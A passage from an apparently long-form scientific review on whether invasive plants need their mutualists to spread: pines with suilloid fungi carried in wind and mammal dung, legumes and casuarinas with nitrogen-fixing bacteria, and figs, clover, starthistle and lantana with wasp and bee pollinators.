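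Hynson and colleagues also grew pine seedlings for seven months in soil collected up to 1 km from a plantation. Mature pines had fungi on their roots however far they stood from a plantation, but fungi in soil from 1 km away colonized a substantial number of seedlings at only two of the five sites. These figures are rough, since fewer than half the seedlings survived and the researchers inferred a lack of fungi partly from failed DNA tests. Still, the fungi seem to have been patchy at that distance, which a survey of mature trees would miss because it includes only the pines that encountered them.

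### Spores in the dung of boar, deer and possums

Spores carried by wind become sparser with distance. A mammal that eats a fungus drops the spores together in its dung, and a gram of deer dung can contain up to 100 million. *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* reports a test of whether such spores still work after passing through the introduced deer and wild boar on Isla Victoria.

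The researchers collected fresh dung in native forest less than 200 m from the plantations. They sanded off the outer millimetre in case spores had landed on it afterwards, ground up the rest, and added about a teaspoonful to each of 160 pots of sterilized soil. Each pot held one seedling of ponderosa pine or Douglas fir. Another 40 pots received sterilized dung.

After nine months, about 30% of the seedlings with boar dung and 15% of those with deer dung had ectomycorrhizas, while none of the controls did. (The detailed counts are slightly higher, at 35% and 16%, even counting every dead seedling as uncolonized.) The seedlings had seven fungi between them, all known from the trees' native range. About 70% of the identifications were species of *Rhizopogon*, which fruit underground like truffles and rely mainly on animals to smell them and dig them up. *S. luteus* appeared on five seedlings.

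The sterilized controls make this strong evidence that the spores survive digestion. It is less certain how far the animals carry them, because all the dung came from near the plantations. Boar elsewhere travel 1 to 12 km in a day, so they probably carry some spores farther. Every seedling in the experiment had dung in its pot, but in the forest a seed must land on or near the dung. The researchers did not test dispersal by wind, so the share of spores that animals carry is unknown.

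Native animals probably contribute little to spreading the fungi near the plantations. The researchers caught one mouse there in three trapping campaigns, while the same method caught about 27 a day in a mainland forest. Boar reached the island only in 1999, decades after the pines. The researchers expect the boar to gradually build up a store of spores in the soil, which would let the trees spread farther. The survey of escaped trees from around 2001 could be a baseline for testing this, because the boar had only just arrived.

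*Novel interactions between non-native mammals and fungi facilitate establishment of invasive pines* (2015) describes a similar experiment in New Zealand with the dung of European red deer and Australian brushtail possums. The dung contained spores and DNA from both native and introduced fungi, but only *Rhizopogon* and *Suillus* colonized the seedlings of lodgepole pine and Douglas fir. The fly agaric, *Amanita muscaria*, did not, although video and DNA showed that the animals ate it. Seedlings of a native beech acquired no fungus from the dung. An animal can therefore eat a fungus and carry its spores without helping it colonize a new tree.

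In Hawaii, Hynson and colleagues found *Rhizopogon* in soil up to 1 km from the plantations. Because the islands have no native ground mammals, the researchers suspect that introduced boar, deer and rats carried it, though they did not test this.

### Why *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* come first

*Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* are the main members of the suilloid fungi. Policelli and colleagues searched the literature for studies of the fungi on invading pines and found 12, from six countries, that met their criteria. All 12 reported at least one suilloid fungus. Across the four studies that sampled at different distances, the suilloid share rose with distance until, at 1,000 m, there were no other fungi. By contrast, in some surveys of established pine forests that are not spreading, suilloids account for less than 5% of the ectomycorrhizas.

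Policelli and colleagues suggest that five traits explain the pattern. The first is dispersal by air. *Suillus* mushrooms are large and numerous at the edges of young forest, and the pores under their caps have more spore-producing surface than the gills of a mushroom the same size. In one native pine forest, a *Suillus* species produced trillions of spores per square kilometre and was the only fungus that colonized seedlings more than a kilometre from the trees.

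The second trait is that the fungi can travel in mammals, as the dung experiments showed. The third is that their spores last, and researchers have found live ones in six-year-old soil. In a burial experiment designed to run for 99 years, *Rhizopogon* spores became better at colonizing seedlings over the first four years. Policelli and colleagues think the spores probably survive for decades, but that is still a projection.

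Fourth, suilloid spores colonize roots quickly. Chemicals from the roots of a compatible pine stimulate them to germinate, so they can stay dormant until a seedling grows nearby. This matters as much as how far the spores travel, because they don't have to arrive in the same season as the seed. They can accumulate in the soil over many years, forming a spore bank, even when no pine seed lands there.

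The fifth trait is that these fungi grow long cords of threads through the soil. The cords can carry water and nutrients over a distance and might link seedlings to older trees. The case for this trait is weaker, because a seedling far from any other pine has no older tree to link to, and Policelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such links help pines to invade.

Policelli and colleagues conclude that pines do not invade without suilloid fungi, but admit that no experiment has tested this directly. The survey evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the studies examined places where pines were spreading and so could not compare successful invasions with failures. Hayward and colleagues also point out that *Suillus* occurs almost everywhere that people have planted pines, so it would turn up at most invasions whether or not they depended on it. Policelli and colleagues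 propose a better test: planting small, isolated plots of pines, giving some plots suilloids and the rest only other kinds of fungi, and seeing which ones spread.

According to Policelli and colleagues, nobody had reported a place where suilloid fungi were present but pines failed to invade. Isla Victoria comes close to being one. Hynson and colleagues note that few pines have escaped on the island, although the earlier research in Argentina had found *S. luteus* in soil more than a kilometre from the plantations. This suggests that having suilloids is not enough for pines to invade, but it does not show that pines can do without them, because the fungus was scarce there and animals ate many of the seeds.

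The fungus and the tree need not come from the same part of the world. Studies of invading pines most often report the North American lodgepole pine paired with the European fungus *S. luteus*. People have given pine fungi many chances to meet new hosts. *Global population structures and demographic history of Suillus luteus* notes that growers took Scots pine from the Old World to North America for Christmas trees and windbreaks, while foresters were planting North American pines across the Southern Hemisphere.

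### From one fungus to dozens

Some pine invasions have more fungi. In *Co-invading ectomycorrhizal fungal succession in pine-invaded mountain grasslands*, Milani, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022) found 47 fungi with slash and loblolly pines that had been spreading in Argentina for thirty years. Earlier surveys listed by Hayward and colleagues had found between 4 and 25 with introduced pines and their relatives.

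Part of the difference may come from how researchers searched. Milani and colleagues examined soil as well as roots, and the earlier surveys ranged from 11 samples to more than 500. Lists of introduced fungi vary widely in general. *Biological invasions*, a global assessment of introduced species, reports that one database lists 180 introduced fungi for New Zealand and another lists more than 2,000.

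The age of the trees probably matters too. Milani and colleagues compared the spores in grassland soil about 150 m and 850 m from the original plantations, and found signs that some fungi dispersed better than others. Under mature invading pines, those differences had disappeared, evidently because slower fungi had caught up within the lifetime of a pine. The fungi on a tree depended on its age but not on how isolated it was.

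This fits the results from Coyhaique, where the invasion was younger. Many ectomycorrhizal fungi cannot survive long in soil without a living host. Hayward and colleagues suggest that once *S. luteus* has helped a pine establish, the pine can support other fungi that could never have colonized the bare grassland themselves. A pine may therefore start with one fungus and have many by the time it is old.

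The Argentine result is therefore consistent with one fungus being enough at the start. But it makes it harder to find out whether one would be enough for a tree's whole life, because other fungi usually arrive before anyone can check. Policelli and colleagues found no strong evidence that more fungal species help the tree. On present evidence, pines don't need many species of fungi to spread.

### What felling leaves in the soil

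Removing the pines does not necessarily remove their fungi. Dickie, St John and colleagues (2014), in *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal*, studied soils at Craigieburn in New Zealand, where lodgepole pine had invaded. Managers had continually removed seedlings from some plots and occasionally cut young trees in others. Elsewhere, dense stands had grown up. Some were still standing, and managers had felled others about three years before the study.

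The researchers took intact soil cores from 24 plots to a greenhouse and planted seedlings in them. Five months later, 5 of the 11 Douglas firs in soil from dense pine stands had ectomycorrhizas (three of six where the pines still stood, and two of five where managers had felled them). None of the 12 Douglas firs had any in soil from plots where managers had kept the pines small or kept them out. The pine invasion had apparently made the soil more suitable for Douglas fir.

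The samples are small. The difference is clear when the four treatments are combined into two groups, but it falls just short of statistical significance when all four are compared separately. Douglas firs with more colonized roots were larger, which suggests that the fungi helped them, though the experiment did not add or remove fungi to test this.

Of 24 lodgepole pine seedlings, 22 had ectomycorrhizas, including four of the six in soil where managers had prevented pines from establishing. Dickie and colleagues think long-lived *Rhizopogon* spores from nearby plantations had already spread across the site. If so, a shortage of fungi no longer protected any of the site from lodgepole pine, and keeping the pines out depended on removing seedlings and seed sources. The native shrub *Kunzea ericoides*, which can also form ectomycorrhizas, formed none in any of the soils.

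The pines left behind nutrients as well as fungi. Where managers had felled the dense stands, the soil had at least 14 times as much nitrate as in the other plots and about three times as much available phosphorus as in the plots where they had controlled the pines. Introduced grasses had spread on the felled plots, and dense grass can keep tree seedlings from establishing, but the greenhouse seedlings faced no such competition. Douglas fir may therefore find a fungus more easily on the felled plots and still struggle to grow there.

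### Pine fungi among native trees

Eucalypt forests, unlike most of the grasslands that pines invade, already have their own ectomycorrhizal fungi. For *Pine-fungal co-invasion alters whole-ecosystem properties of a native eucalypt forest* (2025), Vietorisz, Nash and colleagues sampled soil and roots beneath nine radiata pines and nine eucalypts in New South Wales, Australia. The pines had spread into the forest from a 1960s plantation.

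*Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* were about as abundant beneath the eucalypts as beneath the pines, but some other introduced fungi occurred almost entirely with the pines. The 12 fungi confidently identified as native were generally scarce. Many Australian fungi have not yet been scientifically described, so the true number of native species was probably higher.

A pine seed that landed in this part of the forest would probably find a fungal partner. Yet pines spread slowly through Australian eucalypt forests, as scattered trees rather than in the dense advancing front they form in grassland. Something other than a lack of fungi must be slowing them, probably shade, which pines tolerate poorly. All the sampled trees stood within 200 m of the plantation, so the fungi may be much scarcer deeper in the forest.

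Vietorisz and colleagues do not know whether the suilloid fungi had formed working partnerships with the eucalypts or were only growing on and around their roots. If eucalypts can support these fungi, the fungi could spread through the forest ahead of the pines, and a pine seed could find a fungal partner far from any other pine.

*Equipped for success* (Nickles, Stokes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fly agaric already has such partnerships with a native oak in Colombia, southern beeches in Chile, and southern beeches and sheoaks in Australia. The team sequenced the genomes of 24 fly agarics, nine of them from South Africa, and traced the South African ones to a European lineage that people also took to Australia and Colombia.

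The fly agaric was growing with pines around Cape Town by 1874. The South African mushrooms vary less genetically than European ones, as expected if a limited number of founders arrived. However, they are not clones, and the fungus still reproduces sexually. It now grows with pines from Mexico and California, so in South Africa, too, trees from one continent have a fungal partner from another.

People seem to have helped the fly agaric travel within Africa. They took three tons of soil from the Transvaal, in South Africa, to establish pine plantations in what is now Eswatini, and by 1967 the fungus was among the most common mushrooms in one of the forests there. It seems much less suited than suilloid fungi to leading a pine invasion. Policelli and colleagues describe it as a fungus of older stands that spreads into native habitats more slowly than suilloids do, and in New Zealand it failed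 to spread from dung to seedlings. Nickles and colleagues checked photographs of recent South African finds, and in every one the fungus still appeared to be growing with pines.

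## Nitrogen-fixing bacteria and the spread of legumes and casuarinas

Legumes, the plant family that includes peas, clovers and acacias, get only nitrogen from their root bacteria, whereas pines get water, phosphorus and nitrogen through their root fungi and rarely survive in the field without them. Most soils also contain some nitrogen that roots can absorb without help. A legume that arrives without its bacteria should therefore have a better chance than a pine without its fungi, at least where the soil is not too poor.

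### How a root nodule forms

Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it in that form. Bacteria called rhizobia can convert it into ammonium, which plants can use. About 80% of legumes partner with rhizobia, according to *Putative linkages between below- and aboveground mutualisms during alien plant invasions*. Legume seedlings pick up their rhizobia from the soil.

The partnership begins when the root releases compounds called flavonoids, which attract rhizobia. The bacteria activate a set of nodulation genes and colonize the fine hairs on the root. The root forms a small swelling, called a nodule, where the bacteria live and make ammonium. The plant supplies them with carbon from photosynthesis. When an old nodule breaks down, it releases bacteria that can colonize other roots.

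A bacterium's nodulation genes strongly influence which plants it can partner with. These genes sit on stretches of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another, sometimes of a different genus. A local bacterium that is no use to an introduced legume may therefore become useful by acquiring these genes from an introduced bacterium.

Casuarinas and alders are not legumes, but they form nodules with *Frankia*, another group of bacteria, and exchange carbon for nitrogen in the same way.

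Biologists usually class these partnerships as facultative, because a plant in nitrogen-rich soil can do without the bacteria. In *Cointroductions of Australian acacias and their rhizobial mutualists in the Southern Hemisphere*, Warrington, Ellis and colleagues (2019) grew seedlings of four Australian acacias in sterile sand for six months. Some received rhizobia, with or without a nitrogen solution, and a control group received only the solution. Every seedling that received rhizobia formed nodules, and none of the controls did. The controls were significantly shorter in most comparisons, but the 21 deaths were not clearly linked to treatment.

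The researchers suspect that they added too little nitrogen to replace the bacteria. The experiment shows that an acacia seedling can live for months without nodules, though it usually grows less. It does not show how long an acacia can live without either bacteria or added nitrogen, because no group lacked both.

### Plants that find, bring or lack a partner

Alders generally find compatible *Frankia* wherever people plant them, and many acacias are similarly flexible. *Acacia saligna*, an Australian tree planted in Tunisia to restore vegetation in dry areas, forms nodules there with several kinds of bacteria. *Rhizobium acaciae sp. nov., a new nitrogen-fixing symbiovar isolated from root nodules* describes one of them as a new species of *Rhizobium*, whereas acacias usually partner with *Bradyrhizobium*. This suggests that the tree found a local partner, but a bacterium new to science could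 also have come from Australia unnoticed.

Other plants have brought their bacteria with them. *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, comes from the Americas and is now a weed throughout the tropics. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* (Zenni, Dickie and colleagues, 2016) reports that in India it forms nodules only with rhizobia that came from South America. But *Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbioses* lists *M. pudica* among the species that can form nodules with at least three genera of rhizobia. The Indian plants may therefore have South American bacteria because those were the best partners available, and might have formed nodules with others.

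Australian casuarinas have likewise spread in Florida together with introduced *Frankia*. Zenni and colleagues say that a lack of *Frankia* has limited casuarinas elsewhere. But "limited" can mean anything from slower growth to complete failure, so this does not show that casuarinas need the bacterium to spread.

Leucaena, a tropical American tree grown for fodder and firewood, is the best-known tree legume that lacked a partner. In parts of Australia and Colombia, it had no suitable rhizobia until growers inoculated it. It too can partner with at least three genera of rhizobia, so even a plant that is not especially selective can lack a partner where it is planted.

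### Supplying bacteria with the seed

Farmers had to deal with missing rhizobia long before ecologists studied the problem. All of Australia's grain and forage legumes are introduced, and before European settlement the soils apparently had no rhizobia that could supply them well with nitrogen, according to *Evolution of Diverse Effective N2-Fixing Microsymbionts of Cicer arietinum*. Growers therefore chose strains to suit each crop and the local soils, and imported them from other parts of the world. Worldwide, farmers have been adding selected rhizobia to their land for more than a century.

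Foresters and tree growers did the same. Suppliers widely distributed one strain, TAL 1145, for leucaena and other tropical tree legumes. Tagasaste, a fodder tree introduced to Australia, has its own commercial strain. Inoculating a legume is easier than inoculating a pine nursery with forest soil, because rhizobia grow readily in the laboratory and growers can coat the seed with them.

These records show that the crops did poorly without the right bacteria, but farmers judge a legume by its yield. A field of stunted lupins is a commercial failure even if enough plants set seed to replace themselves.

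Inoculation can also change the soil permanently. Lupins and serradella, a pasture legume, at first needed inoculation in Australia, but compatible strains have since become established in the soil, according to *Closed genomes of commercial inoculant rhizobia provide a blueprint*. Two of the commercial strains for these plants come from Europe. A lupin that escapes from a farm today may find compatible bacteria that would have been missing a century ago.

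The symbiosis genes can spread further than the bacteria that brought them. Since the 1990s, researchers have found that the rhizobia on Australian farm legumes are far more diverse than the strains that growers introduced, partly because genes move between bacteria. For example, the symbiosis genes of CC1192, an inoculant strain for chickpea, moved into other soil bacteria, some of which then became effective partners for the crop.

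The same process probably followed the planting of inoculated trees, but it would be hard to trace. Once an introduced strain has settled in the soil and passed on its genes, a survey may find partners for a tree legume almost everywhere, but the survey alone can't show whether the tree would have had any before people started inoculating.

### A global comparison of legumes with and without nodules

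If missing rhizobia often hold legumes back, legumes that use rhizobia should have reached fewer new regions than legumes that do not. Simonsen, Dinnage and colleagues tested this in *Symbiosis limits establishment of legumes outside their native range* (2017), using 3,213 species that form nodules and 317 that do not. They took each species' native and introduced ranges from an international legume database and divided the world into 51 regions. Their statistical model estimated the chance that each species occurred in each region as an introduced plant.

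After adjustment for other traits, nodulating species occurred in 49.7% fewer introduced regions on average than non-nodulating species. Among the 812 species that had reached at least one new region, the nodulating ones occurred in 37.1% fewer. Non-nodulating species also covered a larger total area, so the gap was not due to nodulating species occupying a few very large regions.

The model allowed for the size of each species' native range, its distance from the equator, whether the species was woody and whether it was annual. Two of these traits should have favoured the nodulating species, because annual legumes and those from higher latitudes tended to spread more, and non-nodulating legumes are mostly tropical and hardly ever annual. The gap also remained when the researchers allowed for how closely the species were related.

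People plant useful legumes more often, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference between nodulating and other species. Simonsen and colleagues counted how many of 11 categories of human use, such as food, forage and wood, the database recorded for each species. Useful species had spread much more. Yet among the roughly 70% of species with no recorded use, nodulating species were still at a disadvantage.

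The disadvantage shrank as the number of uses rose and, based on the model's coefficients, became an advantage between three and four uses. Simonsen and colleagues suggest that people work harder to establish very useful plants, including by inoculating them, and that nitrogen fixation then becomes an advantage. This fits the history of inoculation, but they had no data on which species people had inoculated.

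The count of uses is also a rough measure of how often people planted a species. A species with no recorded use may still have travelled as an ornamental or a stray seed. One of the 11 categories was "weed", which is more a sign that a plant is already spreading than a use, so the count partly measures the outcome it was meant to help explain.

A larger problem is that the database records where a species has established, but not where it was introduced and died. A legume may be missing from a region because it found no rhizobia or because nobody took it there. Simonsen and colleagues also acknowledge that supporting the bacteria might make a plant a weaker competitor. They think this is less likely, because invasive nitrogen-fixing plants in one experiment grew better in fertile soil than other invasive plants.

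The study is good evidence that species that depend on rhizobia spread less widely, and missing bacteria are a plausible cause. But an average cannot show whether these species need the bacteria to spread at all. The same 49.7% could arise if half of the introductions failed completely for lack of a partner, or if every species spread somewhat more slowly.

The number of kinds of rhizobia a legume accepts also seems to affect its spread. Among legumes that form nodules, those that accept many kinds have reached more new regions than those that accept only a few, as one would expect if some introductions fail because the right bacteria are missing.

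In *Mutualisms alter legume niches at a global scale*, a 2026 analysis of 2,668 legumes, those that partner with rhizobia or with ants that defend them occupied more biomes, and generally a wider range of climates and soils, than legumes with neither partner. This result is compatible with the previous one, because rhizobia may let a legume live in more kinds of places on a continent where the bacteria are common and still make it harder for the plant to establish across an ocean.

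### Where invasive acacias got their bacteria

People have taken almost 400 species of acacia beyond their native ranges in Australia, and about 6% of these have become invasive. Many researchers have asked whether the invaders use local bacteria or Australian ones. The answer affects how much a missing partner could limit their spread, because a tree that can use the bacteria already in the soil has little need for Australian ones to arrive.

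Besides their greenhouse experiment, Warrington and colleagues collected nodules from the same four acacias in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, sampling five trees of each species in each country. All the bacteria belonged to *Bradyrhizobium*. To trace their origin, the researchers compared a nodulation gene with the same gene in known strains, and 87% of the bacteria most closely matched strains from native Australian legumes. That figure includes bacteria from the trees in Australia, so it overstates the evidence from abroad. But in a family tree based on the gene, all the bacteria from New Zealand and all but one strain from South Africa fell within an Australian group.

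A second gene, which identifies the bacterium itself, gave a much less clear result. Only 47% matched Australian strains best, and the gene did not separate Australian from South African bacteria well. The mismatch could also arise if local bacteria had acquired Australian nodulation genes, although Warrington and colleagues think the gene transfers they detected probably happened before the bacteria left Australia. The best support for an introduction comes from New Zealand, where *Bradyrhizobium* does not naturally partner with any native legume.

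Later work mostly supports this. Le Roux and Wandrag (2023), in *Co-invasion by Australian Acacia species and rhizobium mutualists*, reviewed the studies and found consistent evidence that a distinctively Australian group of *Bradyrhizobium* has spread with the trees. How the bacteria travelled is unclear. Foresters often imported acacias as saplings, which could have carried them in the soil around their roots, and some growers may have deliberately inoculated the trees.

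Le Roux and Keet (2026), in *Native Cape Fynbos legumes in South Africa*, sampled four pairs of acacia-invaded and uninvaded sites in the shrubland around the Cape. The acacias' nodules contained mostly Australian *Bradyrhizobium*, while the native legumes had mostly native bacteria of another genus, even beside dense acacia thickets. Elsewhere, bacteria introduced with acacias have colonized native legumes and displaced their usual partners.

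The trees also seem to increase the amount of their partner bacteria in the soil. *Importance of soil legacy effects* found more *Bradyrhizobium* in South African soils invaded by acacias than in nearby uninvaded soils. Le Roux, Clusella-Trullas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Biotic Interactions as Mediators of Biological Invasions* that different acacias can share strains. The first acacia to bring suitable bacteria may therefore help later ones.

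This evidence does not show that the acacias needed to bring Australian bacteria with them. *How does familiarity in rhizobial interactions* reports that acacias in South Africa have partnered with both local and introduced rhizobia. *Invasive legumes can associate with many mutualists of native legumes* found that invasive legumes in California could use the rhizobia of native legumes but usually did not. An Australian strain may dominate an acacia's nodules simply because it outcompetes the local bacteria there.

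Having Australian bacteria does not make an acacia invasive either. *Provenance of rhizobial symbionts is similar for invasive and noninvasive acacias* compared two acacias that have invaded California with two that have not, and all four had rhizobia of Australian origin. A separate experiment paired 12 acacia species with 12 strains and found that species invasive somewhere in the world generally grew better with a wider range of strains. But *Differential plant invasiveness is not always driven by host promiscuity* concluded that this flexibility may not explain which acacias invade California. Nearly all the species in the California study are invasive somewhere, so they may all be flexible enough, and something else may be preventing some of them from invading California.

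### Are the bacteria ever a precondition?

In the most direct test, *Reduced availability of rhizobia limits the performance but not invasiveness*, Wandrag, Sheppard and colleagues (2013) studied three Australian acacias that have spread to different degrees in New Zealand. They grew seedlings in soil from under established acacias and in soil from the same sites but away from the trees. They did the same in Australia, where they expected suitable rhizobia to be widespread.

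In New Zealand, seedlings grew less and formed fewer nodules in soil collected away from acacias than in soil from under them. In Australia, the two soils gave similar results. The Australian result helps to rule out the explanation that soil under acacias is simply richer because the trees add nitrogen. If that were the main cause, seedlings in Australia should also have grown better in soil from under the trees.

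The shortage affected all three species about equally, so it cannot explain why some have spread further than others in New Zealand, though it could have slowed all of them. Wandrag and colleagues conclude that it may limit how well acacias establish away from existing trees. *What If Root Nodules Are a Guesthouse for a Microbiome?* states that nodulation does not constrain acacia invasions. That claim is too strong for New Zealand, where the seedlings did worse in soil with fewer suitable bacteria. However, nobody has shown that the shortage stopped an acacia from spreading.

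In pots, adding the bacteria usually made acacia seedlings grow better, which meets one of the tests for a precondition. But there is no record of acacias failing at first, as the pines did in Puerto Rico. Acacias and their bacteria may have reached New Zealand and South Africa together, in which case nobody could have observed how the acacias grew there without the bacteria.

Leucaena and the Australian crops come closer to being examples, because growers saw them do badly before inoculation and better afterwards. But the crop records do not follow plants that escaped from the fields, so they do not show whether inoculation helped the plants spread. Researchers have identified the bacteria that live with *Mimosa pudica* in India, but the evidence does not cover a time when the plant grew there without them.

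On this evidence, rhizobia and *Frankia* usually speed up a species' spread but are rarely a precondition for it across the whole species. At sites where the soil has very little nitrogen and no compatible bacteria, the bacteria may well have to arrive before the plants can spread. A field experiment could test this by sowing an introduced legume at such a site and adding bacteria to some plots, nitrogen fertilizer to others and nothing to the rest. If the untreated plants died or set no seed while plants in both treated groups reproduced, the legume would need nitrogen from some source, and the bacteria would be a precondition only where the soil could not provide it.

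## Pollinators: fig wasps, bumblebees and honeybees

A plant without its pollinator can look healthy and still produce few or no seeds, whereas a legume without its bacteria often looks sickly. When a plant produces fewer seeds because it receives too little suitable pollen, ecologists call this pollen limitation. To test for it, they brush pollen from another plant onto some flowers and leave other flowers to the insects. If the hand-pollinated flowers produce more seeds, the plant was short of pollen.

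Figs have fewer possible pollinators than almost any other plant.

### Figs and their wasps

A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. Overlapping scales almost close its only entrance, a narrow pore, so bees and butterflies cannot reach the flowers. A female fig wasp, about two millimetres long, can squeeze through, though she often loses her wings on the way. Inside, she spreads pollen from the fig where she hatched, lays eggs in some of the flowers and dies.

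Each larva feeds inside one flower, which then produces a wasp instead of a seed, but many of the other flowers produce seeds. Weeks later, the young wasps emerge inside the fig and mate. The wingless males chew a way out, and the females pick up pollen and fly off to find another fig. In about half of all fig species, some trees produce seeds and others produce wasps, but those species depend on wasps just as much.

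Most fig species rely on one or a few species of wasp to set seed, and the wasps can breed only in the right figs. An adult female lives only a day or two, so she must quickly find a tree whose figs are at the right stage. Because the figs on one tree often ripen together, a single planted tree can rarely sustain a wasp population. People have to plant many trees before the wasps can persist.

People have introduced about 60 species of fig to Florida. According to the review of mutualisms by Richardson, Allsopp and colleagues, only three became invasive, and only after their wasps arrived. This is stronger evidence than most before-and-after records, because dozens of other introduced figs grew in the same state without spreading. Florida has two native figs with their own wasps, but those wasps evidently did not make the other introduced figs invasive.

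The three invaders may also have been among the most widely planted figs, since a newly arrived wasp is most likely to survive where its host is common. Heavy planting could then have helped both the wasp and the tree. But it cannot make up for a complete lack of pollination, so planting alone cannot explain the invasions.

New Zealand has no native figs, so it had no local wasps that might have pollinated introduced figs. People planted Australian Moreton Bay and Port Jackson figs there long before the trees' wasps arrived, and the trees began to produce seedlings only after the wasps came.

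A fig species is usually, but not always, pollinated by its own wasp species. When people planted the African fig *Ficus lutea* outside its natural range, wasps that normally pollinate other figs pollinated it. A fig can spread by seed only if some wasp can enter it and deliver the right pollen. To become invasive, it also needs birds or other animals to carry its seeds away.

### Red clover in New Zealand

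Red clover can use more kinds of pollinator than a fig can, but it still reproduced poorly in New Zealand at first. British settlers sowed it for hay and pasture, and it grew well but set so little seed that farmers had to keep importing more.

Red clover flowers need pollen from another plant, and their nectar lies at the bottom of a tube roughly 9 or 10 mm long. Honeybees had been in New Zealand since 1839, but their tongues are only 6.5 to 6.7 mm long, according to Goulson and Derwent's *Synergistic interactions between an exotic honeybee and an exotic weed*. Honeybees sometimes visit red clover for its pollen, or when nectar rises high in the tube, but they are less reliable on it than long-tongued bumblebees. New Zealand had no native bumblebees. In 1885 an acclimatization society in Canterbury released bumblebee queens from England. The bees spread quickly, and farmers were soon harvesting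 their own clover seed.

Goulson and Derwent describe the plant in this episode as white clover, *Trifolium repens*. The usual account names red clover, which makes better biological sense because white clover has shorter flowers that honeybees pollinate well. The species also matters for spread, because white clover creeps by runners and can persist without seed, while a red clover plant usually lives only a few years and then needs a seedling to replace it.

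The history shows that red clover in New Zealand was badly short of pollen, and that honeybees had not solved the problem because the clover's flowers were too long for them. Farmers needed bumblebees to get a good seed crop. But the records, like those of inoculated crops, concern farmers' yields, and nobody counted clover seedlings outside the fields, so it is less certain that the clover needed bumblebees to spread.

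### Honeybees and yellow starthistle

Honeybees visit a wide range of flowers, and people have taken them almost everywhere. Many introduced weeds therefore get most of their visits from honeybees that were also introduced. Ecologists disagree about how much this helps the weeds.

The best-studied case is yellow starthistle, a spiny Eurasian annual that has taken over large areas of grassland in the western United States. It sets little seed with its own pollen. Barthell, Randall and colleagues tested the role of bees in *Promotion of seed set in yellow star-thistle by honey bees* (2001), at two places in mainland California and on Santa Cruz Island, off the state's southern coast. They left some flower heads open and covered others with mesh bags before they flowered. Bags with 5 mm openings kept out only the largest bees, those with 3 mm openings kept out honeybees but admitted small native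 bees, and those with 1 mm openings kept out all bees.

At all three places, heads in the 3 mm mesh bags set significantly less seed. The drop was smaller on the island, where two species of native bee often came through the mesh. Places with more honeybee visits also had more viable seeds per head. The researchers found that plants were not diverting resources from bagged heads to open ones, which would have exaggerated the difference.

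*Seed Set in a Non-Native, Self-Compatible Thistle on Santa Cruz Island* (Barthell, Thorp and colleagues, 2005) reports that honeybees on the island made 6.6 times as many visits to the thistle as all other bees combined. In bags that kept out all bees, seed set never exceeded 5% on the island but was higher at the two mainland sites.

In 1994 Barthell and colleagues (2002) compared starthistle with gumplant, a native that flowers on the island at the same time. Honeybees outnumbered native bees by more than 30 to 1 on the starthistle, while native bees outnumbered honeybees by at least 46 to 1 on the gumplant. This time the team weighed the seed heads instead of counting seeds. In one starthistle plot, heads that honeybees could reach through the 5 mm mesh averaged 0.28 g, heads open only to smaller bees 0.23 g, and heads closed to all bees 0.21 g. Results from the second starthistle plot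 were inconclusive because island foxes chewed so many of the bags. Keeping honeybees out made no significant difference to the gumplant.

Much of a seed head's weight is not seed, so the fall from 0.28 to 0.23 g understates the proportional loss of seed. If we use the 0.21 g heads as the baseline, bee pollination added about 0.07 g, and keeping honeybees out removed roughly 0.05 g of that. This is a rough calculation from one plot, and the mesh may also have deterred some of the small bees, but it suggests that honeybees produced most of the seed that starthistle gained from bees there.

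The experiment shows what honeybees add while they are present, which may be more than the plant would lose if they disappeared. Native bees might visit starthistle more often if honeybees were not taking most of the nectar. Bagging one flower head cannot test this, because honeybees still feed on the flowers around it.

The historical record does not show whether starthistle needed honeybees to become invasive in California. Its seeds appear in Californian building materials from before honeybees reached the state in the mid-1800s. Barthell and colleagues suggest that the bees may later have promoted its spread, but say that their study does not address this directly. The timing is not especially close either, since starthistle was still expanding rapidly in California at the end of the twentieth century, well over a hundred years after the bees arrived.

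### Lantana and tree lupin in Australia

Lantana is a tropical American shrub that forms dense thickets over about 40,000 square kilometres of Australia. Goulson and Derwent first tested its need for pollen in a glasshouse, using 30 flower clusters for each treatment. On average, 1.1% of the flowers set fruit without pollination, 2.2% with pollen from the same plant and 8.1% with pollen from another plant.

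They then let a honeybee that had been feeding on one lantana visit five flower clusters on another, and repeated this with 16 plants. Fruit set averaged 10.8%, compared with 1.8% for unvisited clusters on the same plants. All these percentages are low because only some of a cluster's flowers are open at any one time, and each cluster had only one chance of pollination. In the wild, insects visit a cluster over several days.

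For the field study, Goulson and Derwent travelled about 2,000 km through Queensland and sampled 63 sites in or near 25 parks. At each site they counted the insects on 400 flower clusters and the fruit on ten. Honeybees made 62.9% of the visits, butterflies 30.5% and native bees 4.0%. Most native Australian bees have tongues too short to reach lantana nectar. The researchers saw only honeybees visiting the flowers at 18 sites, including the five with the highest fruit set.

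Fruit set rose with the number of honeybees, even after the researchers allowed for the date and the size of the lantana population. This makes a shortage of pollen likely at some sites, but the evidence is a correlation, and good weather or rich soil could increase both bees and fruit. Hand-pollinating some of the wild flowers would have tested for a shortage more directly.

Fruit set also rose with butterfly numbers, and butterflies were more common in the north, where honeybees were scarce. Lantana grows there too, and covers almost all of Forty Mile Scrub National Park in north Queensland. Honeybees may therefore be important to lantana in southern Queensland without being necessary for its spread across the state. Goulson and Derwent suggest removing hives from around infestations, especially in the south, and call for controlled experiments to test whether this would work.

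Tree lupin, a Californian shrub, has two introduced pollinators in Tasmania. Honeybees came first, and the European bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* followed in 1992. Native insects rarely visit the flowers, which a bee has to force open. *Pollination of the invasive exotic shrub Lupinus arboreus (Fabaceae) by introduced bees* (Stout, Kells and Goulson, 2002) compared places with different rates of bee visits. Where either bee visited more often, a larger share of the flowers set seed and more ovules per flower were fertilized.

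Bumblebees may not make the lupin a much worse weed. Stout and colleagues thought they might make no difference to its seed production, because honeybees were already pollinating it. An additional pollinator increases seed production only if the plant is still short of pollen.

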